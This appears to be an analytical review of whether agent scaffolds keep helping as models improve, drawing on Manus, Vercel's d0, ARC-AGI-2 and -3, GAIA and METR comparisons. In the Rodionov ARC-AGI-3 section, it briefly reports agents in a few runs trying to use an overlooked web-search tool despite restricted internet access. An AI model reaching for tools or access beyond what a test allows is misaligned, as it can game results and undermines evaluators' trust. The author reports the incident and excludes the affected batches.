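Manus is a general-purpose agent that works in its own virtual computer. Its developers built a scaffold around other companies' models instead of training their own. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, explains that at his previous company he had trained models from scratch for search and information extraction, and GPT-3 and another general model made them irrelevant "overnight". Improvements from training, then, may not last either. A scaffold also let his team ship improvements in hours instead of weeks.

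By July 2025 the team had rebuilt Manus's framework four times, "each time after discovering a better way to shape context". Ji doesn't say what each rebuild changed or which models the versions used, but he describes one design the team tried and dropped, and several it kept.

The dropped design loaded tools only when the agent needed them, to keep the model from choosing badly among hundreds of tools. This raised costs. When a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored computation, which at the time cut the price of Claude Sonnet input from $3 to $0.30 per million tokens. These savings matter a great deal to Manus because it reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes. Tool descriptions usually sit near the start of the context, so changing them means paying full price for everything after them. The design also confused the model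 and led to invalid calls, because the record still mentioned tools that were no longer available.

Manus now keeps all the tool descriptions in place and, when a tool should be unavailable, blocks the tokens that would begin its name so the model can't choose it. All browser tools have names that start with "browser_", for example, so the scaffold can allow or forbid the whole group at once.

Ji also recommends several other methods that the team kept:

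- The agent stores material in files. The scaffold can then drop a web page's text from the context as long as it keeps the address, because the agent can fetch the page again.
- The agent keeps rewriting a to-do list. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and the list repeats the goals at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to lose track of them.
- Failed actions and error messages stay in the record, so that the model is less likely to repeat them.
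- The scaffold slightly varies the wording and format of the record. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, the model tended to fall into a rhythm and copy its earlier actions.

The to-do list and the varied wording compensate for weaknesses that a later model might not have. A change in pricing might make the rules about stable text pointless, but a more capable model would not, because those rules depend on how providers store computation and charge for it.

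Ji says his team rebuilt the framework because it learned how to do the job better, which would mean the earlier versions were poorly designed rather than made obsolete by a new model. However, he published no scores, and some of the discoveries may have depended on new models. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025) reports that by December Ji was describing further changes, including to how Manus managed its tools and coordinated several agents. Each version lasted a few months at most, but this reflects how fast the team worked and doesn't show how much of a version's gains would have lasted with a new model.

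### Vercel's test with five queries

People who favour simple scaffolds often cite d0, an internal agent at the web-hosting company Vercel. Employees ask it questions in Slack, and it answers them by writing database queries. *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* (Andrew Qu, Vercel, December 2025) describes how the company cut d0 from 17 tools to two. One runs shell commands, which the model uses to search the files describing the company's data, and the other runs the finished query.

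| Average over five queries | 17 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The test had only five queries, so the rise in the success rate from 80% to 100% comes from one query. The figures also don't quite fit together. Qu says that the old agent's worst case took 100 steps before failing, but one run of that length would bring the average of five runs to at least 20 steps. The new agent was probably faster, given the large savings in time, but the test is too small to establish that it was more accurate.

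Both versions of d0 in Qu's post use Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison suggests that the old tools were a burden on that model. It does not show that they ever helped an older model, so it can't show that a gain expired. Qu thinks the team had been solving problems that the model could handle by itself. He also says that the team had to adjust the old constraints with every model update and spent more time maintaining the scaffold than improving the agent. This maintenance work was a good reason to simplify d0 whether or not the tools had once been useful.

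The new agent also depended on work Vercel had already done to give its data files consistent names and clear definitions. Qu warns that direct access to badly documented data would just produce "faster bad queries".

### Whether to build for today's model

Qu's general conclusion from d0 is "Build for the model that you'll have in six months". Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who work on Claude Code at Anthropic, hold a similar view. In an interview quoted in Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering Real?*, Cherny said that the "secret sauce" is all in the model and called Claude Code "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". He said the team rewrote it from scratch about every three or four weeks, which was feasible because Claude wrote the code so well.

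The best argument for building little scaffolding is that old layers can hide what a new model can do, and someone has to maintain them in the meantime. *Scaffolding Is a Tax* is a developer's first-hand account of abstractions that made sense for GPT-4, became unnecessary with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and felt "actively clunky" with a later Codex model.

Ji, by contrast, argues that "no amount of raw capability replaces the need for memory, environment, and feedback". Chase thinks that "a big reason for the popularity of Claude Code is the harness itself", even though its creators call it a thin wrapper. In *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani recommends engineering a fix for every mistake an agent makes, so that the agent never repeats it.

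The best argument for scaffolds is that users need reliable work from the model they have now, and a scaffold can change its results a lot. *Harness engineering same model different product* reports that LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. But this 13.7-point gain was measured on one model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with a successor, which could make most of the work unnecessary.

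All of these people have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic sells access to models, LangChain sells tools for building scaffolds, Manus is itself a scaffold, and d0's new design runs on Vercel's sandbox product. Their views fit their businesses fairly well, which is a reason to give their specific experiences more weight than their general advice.

The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they use "scaffolding" to mean different things. *Scaffolding Is a Tax* recommends keeping good prompts, tests of whether the agent succeeded, and records of past runs, all of which are part of a scaffold in the broad sense. Claude Code's wrapper may have had little code, but its system prompt kept growing until Anthropic cut most of it. Both sides want the model to have files, tools and feedback. Fixed procedures and guards against particular mistakes are more doubtful.

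Osmani's advice on those guards conflicts with Qu's experience. Osmani's rule is to add a fix for every mistake, but Qu reports that months of doing so made d0 slower and harder to maintain, because "every edge case meant another patch". A fix may well be worth adding when the current model keeps making the mistake. But under Osmani's rule the fixes only accumulate, so developers also need to test, with each new model, whether the agent still needs the old ones.

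## ARC-AGI: scaffolded systems overtaken by new models, and scaffolds that still help

Auto-GPT, LangChain and Manus changed for several reasons at once, and their developers published few scores. The ARC-AGI benchmarks provide better evidence on timing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, tests scaffolded systems and ordinary models on the same unpublished tasks and publishes their scores and costs. These records show how long a scaffold stayed ahead of ordinary models (its lead time). Experiments on the newest benchmark also show what scaffolds add to 2026 models.

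### Puzzles and games

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule moves particles from inside spaceship-like shapes out to the ship's nose. Several rules may fit the examples but give different answers for the new grid, so a system gets two guesses. In testing, at least two people solved each puzzle, and people took about five minutes on average. The main leaderboard uses 120 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish.

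ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game at launch, while frontier models scored below 1%.

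### Land's 29 attempts per puzzle

An independent researcher built the scaffold that led ARC-AGI-2 in early February 2026. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how it works:

1. Three models make up to 29 separate attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of them, Google's Gemini 3 Preview seven, and Claude Opus 4.5 one. Eight attempts read the grids as text, ten see them as a picture, and eleven write a program that applies the rule.
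2. If the early attempts agree, the scaffold skips the rest to save money.
3. Three calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and proposes the two likeliest answers. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer.
4. Each judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice one. The scaffold submits the two grids with the most points.

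Land used judges because attempts at a hard puzzle often share the same mistake. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges selected the only correct attempt. They picked the correct answer for seven more of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles than a majority vote would have. Judging made up only 13% of the cost.

Land also tried telling the models how to reason, for example to identify objects first or look for symmetry. More detailed instructions made the system worse on the hardest puzzles, so he kept the prompts minimal. His scaffold therefore mostly adds computation and a way to choose between answers. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, making 42% fewer errors for about 20 times the price.

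### Nine days in first place

ARC Prize announced Land's score on 3 February 2026, when it was the highest on the leaderboard. On 12 February, an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's system for difficult reasoning problems, passed it with a reported 84.6%. The lead lasted nine days from the announcement, or 59 days from 15 December, when Land submitted his system.

Land's system relied mainly on another company's model, so the two scores don't show what his scaffold would add to Deep Think, or whether it had stopped being useful. Land expects the same design to score higher with stronger models, but with a smaller lead over the best single model.

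Deep Think may also run its own search inside Google's service. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares an earlier version of Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49 a puzzle, and Deep Think presumably cost $44.26. The 90-fold difference suggests that Deep Think does far more computation, perhaps by exploring several solutions and selecting one. If so, an unpublished Google scaffold overtook Land's.

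Training on similar puzzles may have helped too. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, even though the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Such training could make search unnecessary on this benchmark without making it less useful on unfamiliar problems.

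Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google released in early 2026, is a better comparison because it is an ordinary model. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that it scored 77.1%, up from its predecessor's 31.1%. On a separate set of tests, it used about as many tokens as its predecessor, which suggests the model itself had improved.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, first preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
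| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high reasoning | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | $0.96 |

In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed. He thinks failures inflated the cost of the official run even more, so he considers the $19.69 a puzzle from his own run more representative. Even at that price, the system cost about 20 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the official run, an API restriction also prevented the models from testing their programs as they wrote them, so the score of 72.9% may understate what the system could do.

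In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think had similarly overtaken ARC-AGI-2 agents built by Pang and Berman. But Poetiq then built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54.0%, 23 points above the model alone. Land's paper mistakenly describes the 54.0% as a standalone model's score.

### What GPT-6 Astra gained by keeping its reasoning

ARC Prize kept the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold plain so that it could compare models on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to this scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

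OpenAI kept the private reasoning and compacted old text instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize now reports results from two scaffolds. Its Standard harness works the same way for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra's scores on unpublished games with both harnesses, which it released on the same day in September 2026.

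| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

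Astra did far better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting. In the 167 cases that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, so extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain.

The gain from scaffolding seems to have been larger for Astra, the stronger model, than for Sol. At maximum effort, keeping the reasoning and compacting the record added 25.0 points to Sol's score and 35.9 to Astra's, which removed 29% of Sol's shortfall from a perfect score and 96% of Astra's. The comparison is rough because Sol's scores come from OpenAI's test on public games and Astra's from ARC Prize's test on unpublished ones. But the gain could plausibly last as models improve, because no model can reread reasoning that the scaffold has deleted, and more is lost when the deleted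 reasoning is better.

The result is weaker evidence for elaborate scaffolds, because the adapter contains no procedure for playing the games and mainly preserves information. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Standard harness removes something Astra came to rely on in training. The adapter's gain might be close to zero compared with how Astra runs in OpenAI's own products.

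The two settings lost their lead quickly here too. About five weeks after OpenAI published Sol's 38.3%, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The settings still added 36 points to Astra's score. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, much of the news coverage obscured this by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the leaderboard. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

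### Procedures the model could have devised itself

The adapter changes what the model can remember. Other experiments tested whether prescribing how the model should work also helps. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can save files and run programs. The simplest kept a written description of the game's rules. Each of the other three added one component to the agent before it: first a program that simulates the game, then prompts to simplify that program, and finally a check of the simulation against everything the agent had observed.

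With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a better model or more reasoning effort often raised the score more than a change of agent did. The agent with all the additions always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. The simulation alone wasn't always useful, and with GPT-5.5 the simplest agent, which had only a written description, did better than the one with just the simulation added. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the simplest agent completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize (2026) likewise found that one prize-winning entry in an ARC-AGI-3 contest did best with all its extra components switched off.

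Newer models may also build such simulations themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to handle navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The model seems to have absorbed work that a scaffold would otherwise do, though the scaffold's instructions may have encouraged it to write these tools.

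All four of Rodionov's agents shared some organisation designed for ARC-AGI-3, so comparing them couldn't show what that organisation was worth. In his October study, Rodionov therefore compared a specialised agent with general ones that also ran, unchanged, on mazes and Terminal-Bench:

- *Baseline* reads a description of the environment and works until it finishes.
- *Stop-and-report* changes one instruction, telling the model to stop and report whenever it is unsure. Nobody answers the report. A script reminds the model of its goal and tells it to continue.
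- *Scripted resets* adds the script for restarting lost levels, so it is no longer fully general.
- *Specialised* is the simplest agent from the earlier study. It files observations by level and attempt, handles resets, and requires a written description of the rules.

None of them supplies the rules or solution of a particular game. Rodionov ran each agent three times on the 25 public games, hid the games' names, and restricted internet access. In 15 of 8,424 task runs across the whole study, the agent tried to use a web-search tool that he had overlooked. He excluded every batch that contained such an attempt. The scores below are mean RHAE, and the last column shows the share of the gap between Baseline's score and 100% that the specialised agent closed.

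| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted resets | Specialised | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 79% |

The specialised agent's worst run beat Baseline's best run in every row. At extra-high effort, it added 20.7 points to GPT-5.5's score and 21.4 to Sol's, so the gain did not shrink when the model changed. At maximum effort the gain fell to 8.3 points, but Baseline was already near the ceiling, and the specialised agent recovered an even larger share of the points Baseline missed. The evidence for Stop-and-report is weaker, since its scores overlapped with Baseline's in three of the four rows.

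Sol could get most of this benefit without the specialised scaffold. Raising its effort from extra high to maximum lifted Baseline's score from 70.8% to 89.6% at slightly lower cost. The specialised agent at extra-high effort cost about 1.7 times as much as Baseline. Baseline with Sol at extra-high effort also nearly matched the specialised agent with GPT-5.5, for about a quarter of the cost. Sol is newer than the public games, so it may have seen some of them in training.

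Results in the other environments were mixed. Stop-and-report did better than Baseline in seven of eight maze comparisons, but on Terminal-Bench the differences ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Giving the models practice mazes before the real one lowered GPT-5.5's scores but, at the same effort setting, raised those of Sol, the newer model, by about two points.

OpenAI and Rodionov both tested Sol at maximum effort on the public games, so their results can be roughly compared. Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, 38.3% once it kept its reasoning, 89.6% in Rodionov's Baseline, and 97.9% in his specialised agent. The largest increase came with Baseline, which let the model run programs, save files and view the games as images. That increase can't be attributed to the tools alone, because Rodionov also told the model to use as few actions as possible, whereas OpenAI didn't tell it how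 the games would be scored. Still, the general set-up seems to have mattered much more for Sol than the specialised procedures did.

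## Controlled tests of scaffolds on recent models: GAIA and METR's time horizons

Most of the comparisons so far come from leaderboards, company reports or people testing their own designs. Starace, an independent researcher, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, each ran more controlled tests on models from 2025 and 2026. Starace found that changing the scaffold could change one model's score by up to 28 points. METR found no detectable difference when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code or Codex.

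### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for testing general-purpose assistants. Answering one may involve searching the web, reading an attached file and combining several facts. Starace used the 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions whose answers are public. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an explanation after seeing the results.

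He compared three scaffolds:

- *ReAct* is the basic agent loop, in the default version from a public library of evaluations.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater* gives the model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a complete plan without using tools. A fresh prompt then tells it to carry out the plan.

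The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from least to most capable, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

Starace predicted that stronger models would have a smaller gap between their best and worst scaffolds. The table gives these gaps in percentage points. A software fault ended 314 of the Anthropic runs early, so Starace calculated the gaps twice, once counting those runs as failures and once excluding them.

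| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With the faulty runs excluded, the Anthropic models fit the prediction on Level 1, where the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. They don't fit it on Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap in the study.

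But a gap between best and worst doesn't show whether a scaffold helped. On Level 2, Haiku scored 50.7% in Planner-Actor-Rater, 31.4% in ReAct and 24.5% in planner-then-executor, so part of its gap comes from a scaffold that probably made it worse. The gain over ReAct is more informative. These are the Level 2 figures without the faulty runs:

| Model | ReAct score | Gain from Planner-Actor-Rater | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds | Gain from planner-then-executor |
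|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 19.3 | 28% | 0.81 | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 22.1 | 46% | 0.97 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 27.9 | 63% | 1.40 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 5.8 | 19% | 0.29 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 1.6 | 7% | 0.09 | 5.8 |

Among the Anthropic models, the more capable ones gained more from Planner-Actor-Rater on every measure. But Gemini and GPT-5.5, which had the highest ReAct scores, gained the least from the scaffold. Starace concludes that the scaffold's benefit depended more on the model's family than on its capability.

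A scaffold that suits one model can be a poor choice for another. The planner-then-executor scaffold gave Gemini the highest Level 2 score in the study, 86.0%, at the lowest cost, $0.23 per correct answer. On Level 1, the same scaffold cut Haiku's score from 45.9% to 22.6%.

### What the mixed-effects test shows

Starace tested his prediction with a logistic mixed-effects model, which estimates how each factor changes the log-odds of a correct answer:

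log-odds = constant + scaffold + model + level + (scaffold × model) + question

The question term accounts for some questions being harder than others for every model. The scaffold × model term, called an *interaction*, lets a scaffold's effect differ between models. Starace fitted the equation with and without the interaction and checked whether adding it improved the fit by more than chance would.

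The effect of a scaffold differed between models, with a χ² statistic of 122.2 on 8 degrees of freedom when he excluded the faulty runs and 83.0 when he kept them (*p* < 0.0001 in both cases). The test doesn't show the direction of the differences, but the individual estimates do.

With the faulty runs excluded, Planner-Actor-Rater raised log-odds by 1.20 for Opus, about the same for Sonnet, 0.67 for Haiku, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-5.5. With all runs included, the increase for Opus was only 0.40, and no other model's differed from it significantly. The differences between models then came from planner-then-executor, which helped Gemini more than Opus and hurt Haiku. The finding that Opus gained unusually much therefore depends on excluding the faulty runs.

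The test may also overstate how certain its results are. It adjusts for each question's general difficulty and then treats repeated attempts as independent, but some questions may consistently suit a particular model and scaffold. Even so, the estimates don't support the prediction that scaffold gains shrink steadily as models get stronger.

### Problems with the GAIA comparison

The software fault affected the scaffolds unevenly. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library didn't recognise, and runs that received it failed. On Level 2, this ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 in planner-then-executor, but none in ReAct.

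Counting those runs as failures makes the two structured scaffolds look worse than they were. Excluding them could also bias the results, because the fault tended to occur after the software had removed old web addresses from a long record, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions. Without the fault, Opus's gain would have been 14 points if all 43 affected Planner-Actor-Rater runs had failed, and 31 if all had succeeded. The 28-point figure assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest, so it is probably somewhat too high.

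ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser that the model had to operate step by step, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. The comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of planning and better tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and Opus's Level 2 scores in them differed by only 1.3 points. The search tool might explain much of the 28-point gain. On average, the models made 22 tool calls per Level 2 question in ReAct and fewer than nine in either of the others, as one would expect if a single search replaced several browser actions.

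Starace had planned to enable the models' reasoning mode but left it off to control costs. Leaving it off probably favours scaffolds that make a model plan, because with reasoning on, the model could plan privately in ReAct too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a similar effect on difficult coding tasks. Turning off reasoning lowered the score of Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, by 11 points in the minimal mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in Claude Code and OpenCode. This is weak support, since the test used only 45 tasks.

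Reasoning may not have been off for every model, because Starace sent no reasoning settings and each model used its provider's default. If Google's or OpenAI's default included some reasoning, that could explain why Planner-Actor-Rater helped mainly the Anthropic models.

Starace did the work alone, and nobody seems to have repeated it. GAIA's validation answers are public, so models may have memorised some of them, and he didn't carry out his planned check on the unpublished test questions. His result is good evidence that scaffold gains can be large on a strong model with reasoning disabled, but much weaker evidence about how such models behave in normal use.

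### METR's time horizon

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time that people with relevant expertise need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

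An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives the method in three steps. The researchers assemble a varied set of tasks, record how long people take and how often each agent succeeds, and fit a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*β*(ln *t* − ln *h*)</sup>)

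where *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires more reliable success.

Each time horizon applies to a model together with a particular scaffold, so a better scaffold could lengthen the horizon without any change to the model.

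Such gains are difficult to compare across models, because equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A scaffold that doubled the horizons of an old model and a new one wouldn't necessarily have helped them equally.

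### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR takes most of its measurements with ReAct and a scaffold called Triframe. Some people suspected that these measurements understate what models can do, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR's Nikola Jurkovic tested this in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026).

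Triframe makes several model calls before each action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, though Jurkovic considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

Jurkovic compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. He estimated uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizons for each one. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so it showed no clear advantage. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, so the results favoured Triframe, but not significantly.

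These percentages show which scaffold was probably better but don't measure the size of the difference, and the comparison could have missed a moderate one. Jurkovic concludes only that Claude Code and Codex don't make "a huge difference" for these models.

He considered several other explanations for the result:

- Claude Code may need more tokens than ReAct. He raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in Claude Code, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.
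- Technical faults might have held the products back. He read runs in which they did unusually badly, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks.
- OpenAI had a separate model, GPT-5-Codex, that might use Codex much better. Jurkovic didn't test it but doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

The runs also showed some ways the products were poorly suited to the tasks. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, the model sometimes used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

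Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR hadn't specifically optimised either scaffold for a model family, so a model may suit a scaffold without being designed for it. Triframe also seems to have remained useful for GPT-5, which came out eleven months after o1-preview. But the note doesn't include the size of the gain over ReAct for either model, so readers can't calculate how much of Triframe's original benefit remained.

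### Why Starace and METR got different results

The strength of the baselines probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Starace compared structured scaffolds with an unmodified ReAct agent that lacked their search tool. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds it had long used for autonomous work, and its baseline for GPT-5 was Triframe, an elaborate scaffold. METR's result therefore shows that a good scaffold may be hard to improve on, but it doesn't show that a model does equally well without one.

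The tasks differ too. Many GAIA questions require finding information online, so an agent's success can depend on its search tool. METR's tasks are mostly software work, for which ordinary command-line tools may be enough.

A scaffold built for a particular kind of work doesn't always help either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared a purpose-built accounting scaffold with a plain loop on up to 160 tasks. Grok 4.5 was the only one of eight models whose average score rose significantly after correction for multiple tests, gaining 7.5 points (95% interval 5.0 to 10.2).

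Jurkovic notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. A scaffold that stops to report or ask for direction can help a programmer but be wasteful in a test where nobody will answer. METR's result is less informative about those products in ordinary use, where a user can correct a bad plan early.

Finally, small studies often can't distinguish a scaffold effect from the normal variation between runs. To measure this variation, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated some of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged set-up. Changing the model altered 26%.

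They estimate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. On the larger set, eight of their twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

Given these bounds, the choice among established coding scaffolds probably doesn't usually make a large difference to scores on this benchmark. One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode didn't let the model continue when a response reached the length limit. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

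A scaffold from the model's own developer had no clear advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of models and scaffolds, likewise reports that how well a developer's model and scaffold perform together, relative to other combinations, depends on the task. That evidence is less reliable because it comes from one run per task and the combinations had different settings and budgets.

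### Stronger models and newer models

Starace compares Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are weaker and stronger models from roughly the same period, so the results can't show what happens when a company replaces Opus 4.7 with its successor. A small current model may have learned to plan, use tools and check its work from the same kind of training as a large current one, while an older large model may not have. Haiku 4.5 is therefore a poor substitute for an older Opus, even if their scores match.

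A newer model may also have learned to do what the scaffold does, or been trained to use that type of scaffold. Comparing small and large models from the same year may not show either change.

METR has informally tested Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and found no major improvement over its own scaffolds with any of them. These tests span model generations, but they can't show how long a gain lasts if there was no gain to begin with.

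Hu and colleagues came closer by running the same two scaffolds on successive Qwen and DeepSeek models. On 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max. With the DeepSeek models, the advantage was small at first, then grew, and had almost vanished by V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. On ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, which added 8.8 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 7.3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

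These results and Claude Code's growing advantage on CORE-Bench suggest that the type of task matters. But the last difference between the Qwen scores is only eight tasks, and Hu and colleagues turned off reasoning for all ten models. They also ran older models with a 2026 version of OpenCode, whereas a developer facing an upgrade has an old scaffold and a new model.

### A clean test across generations

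To measure retention properly, researchers would have to change the model and keep almost everything else the same:

- *The models* should be at least three successive releases from one product line and price tier, all with reasoning set as people normally use it.
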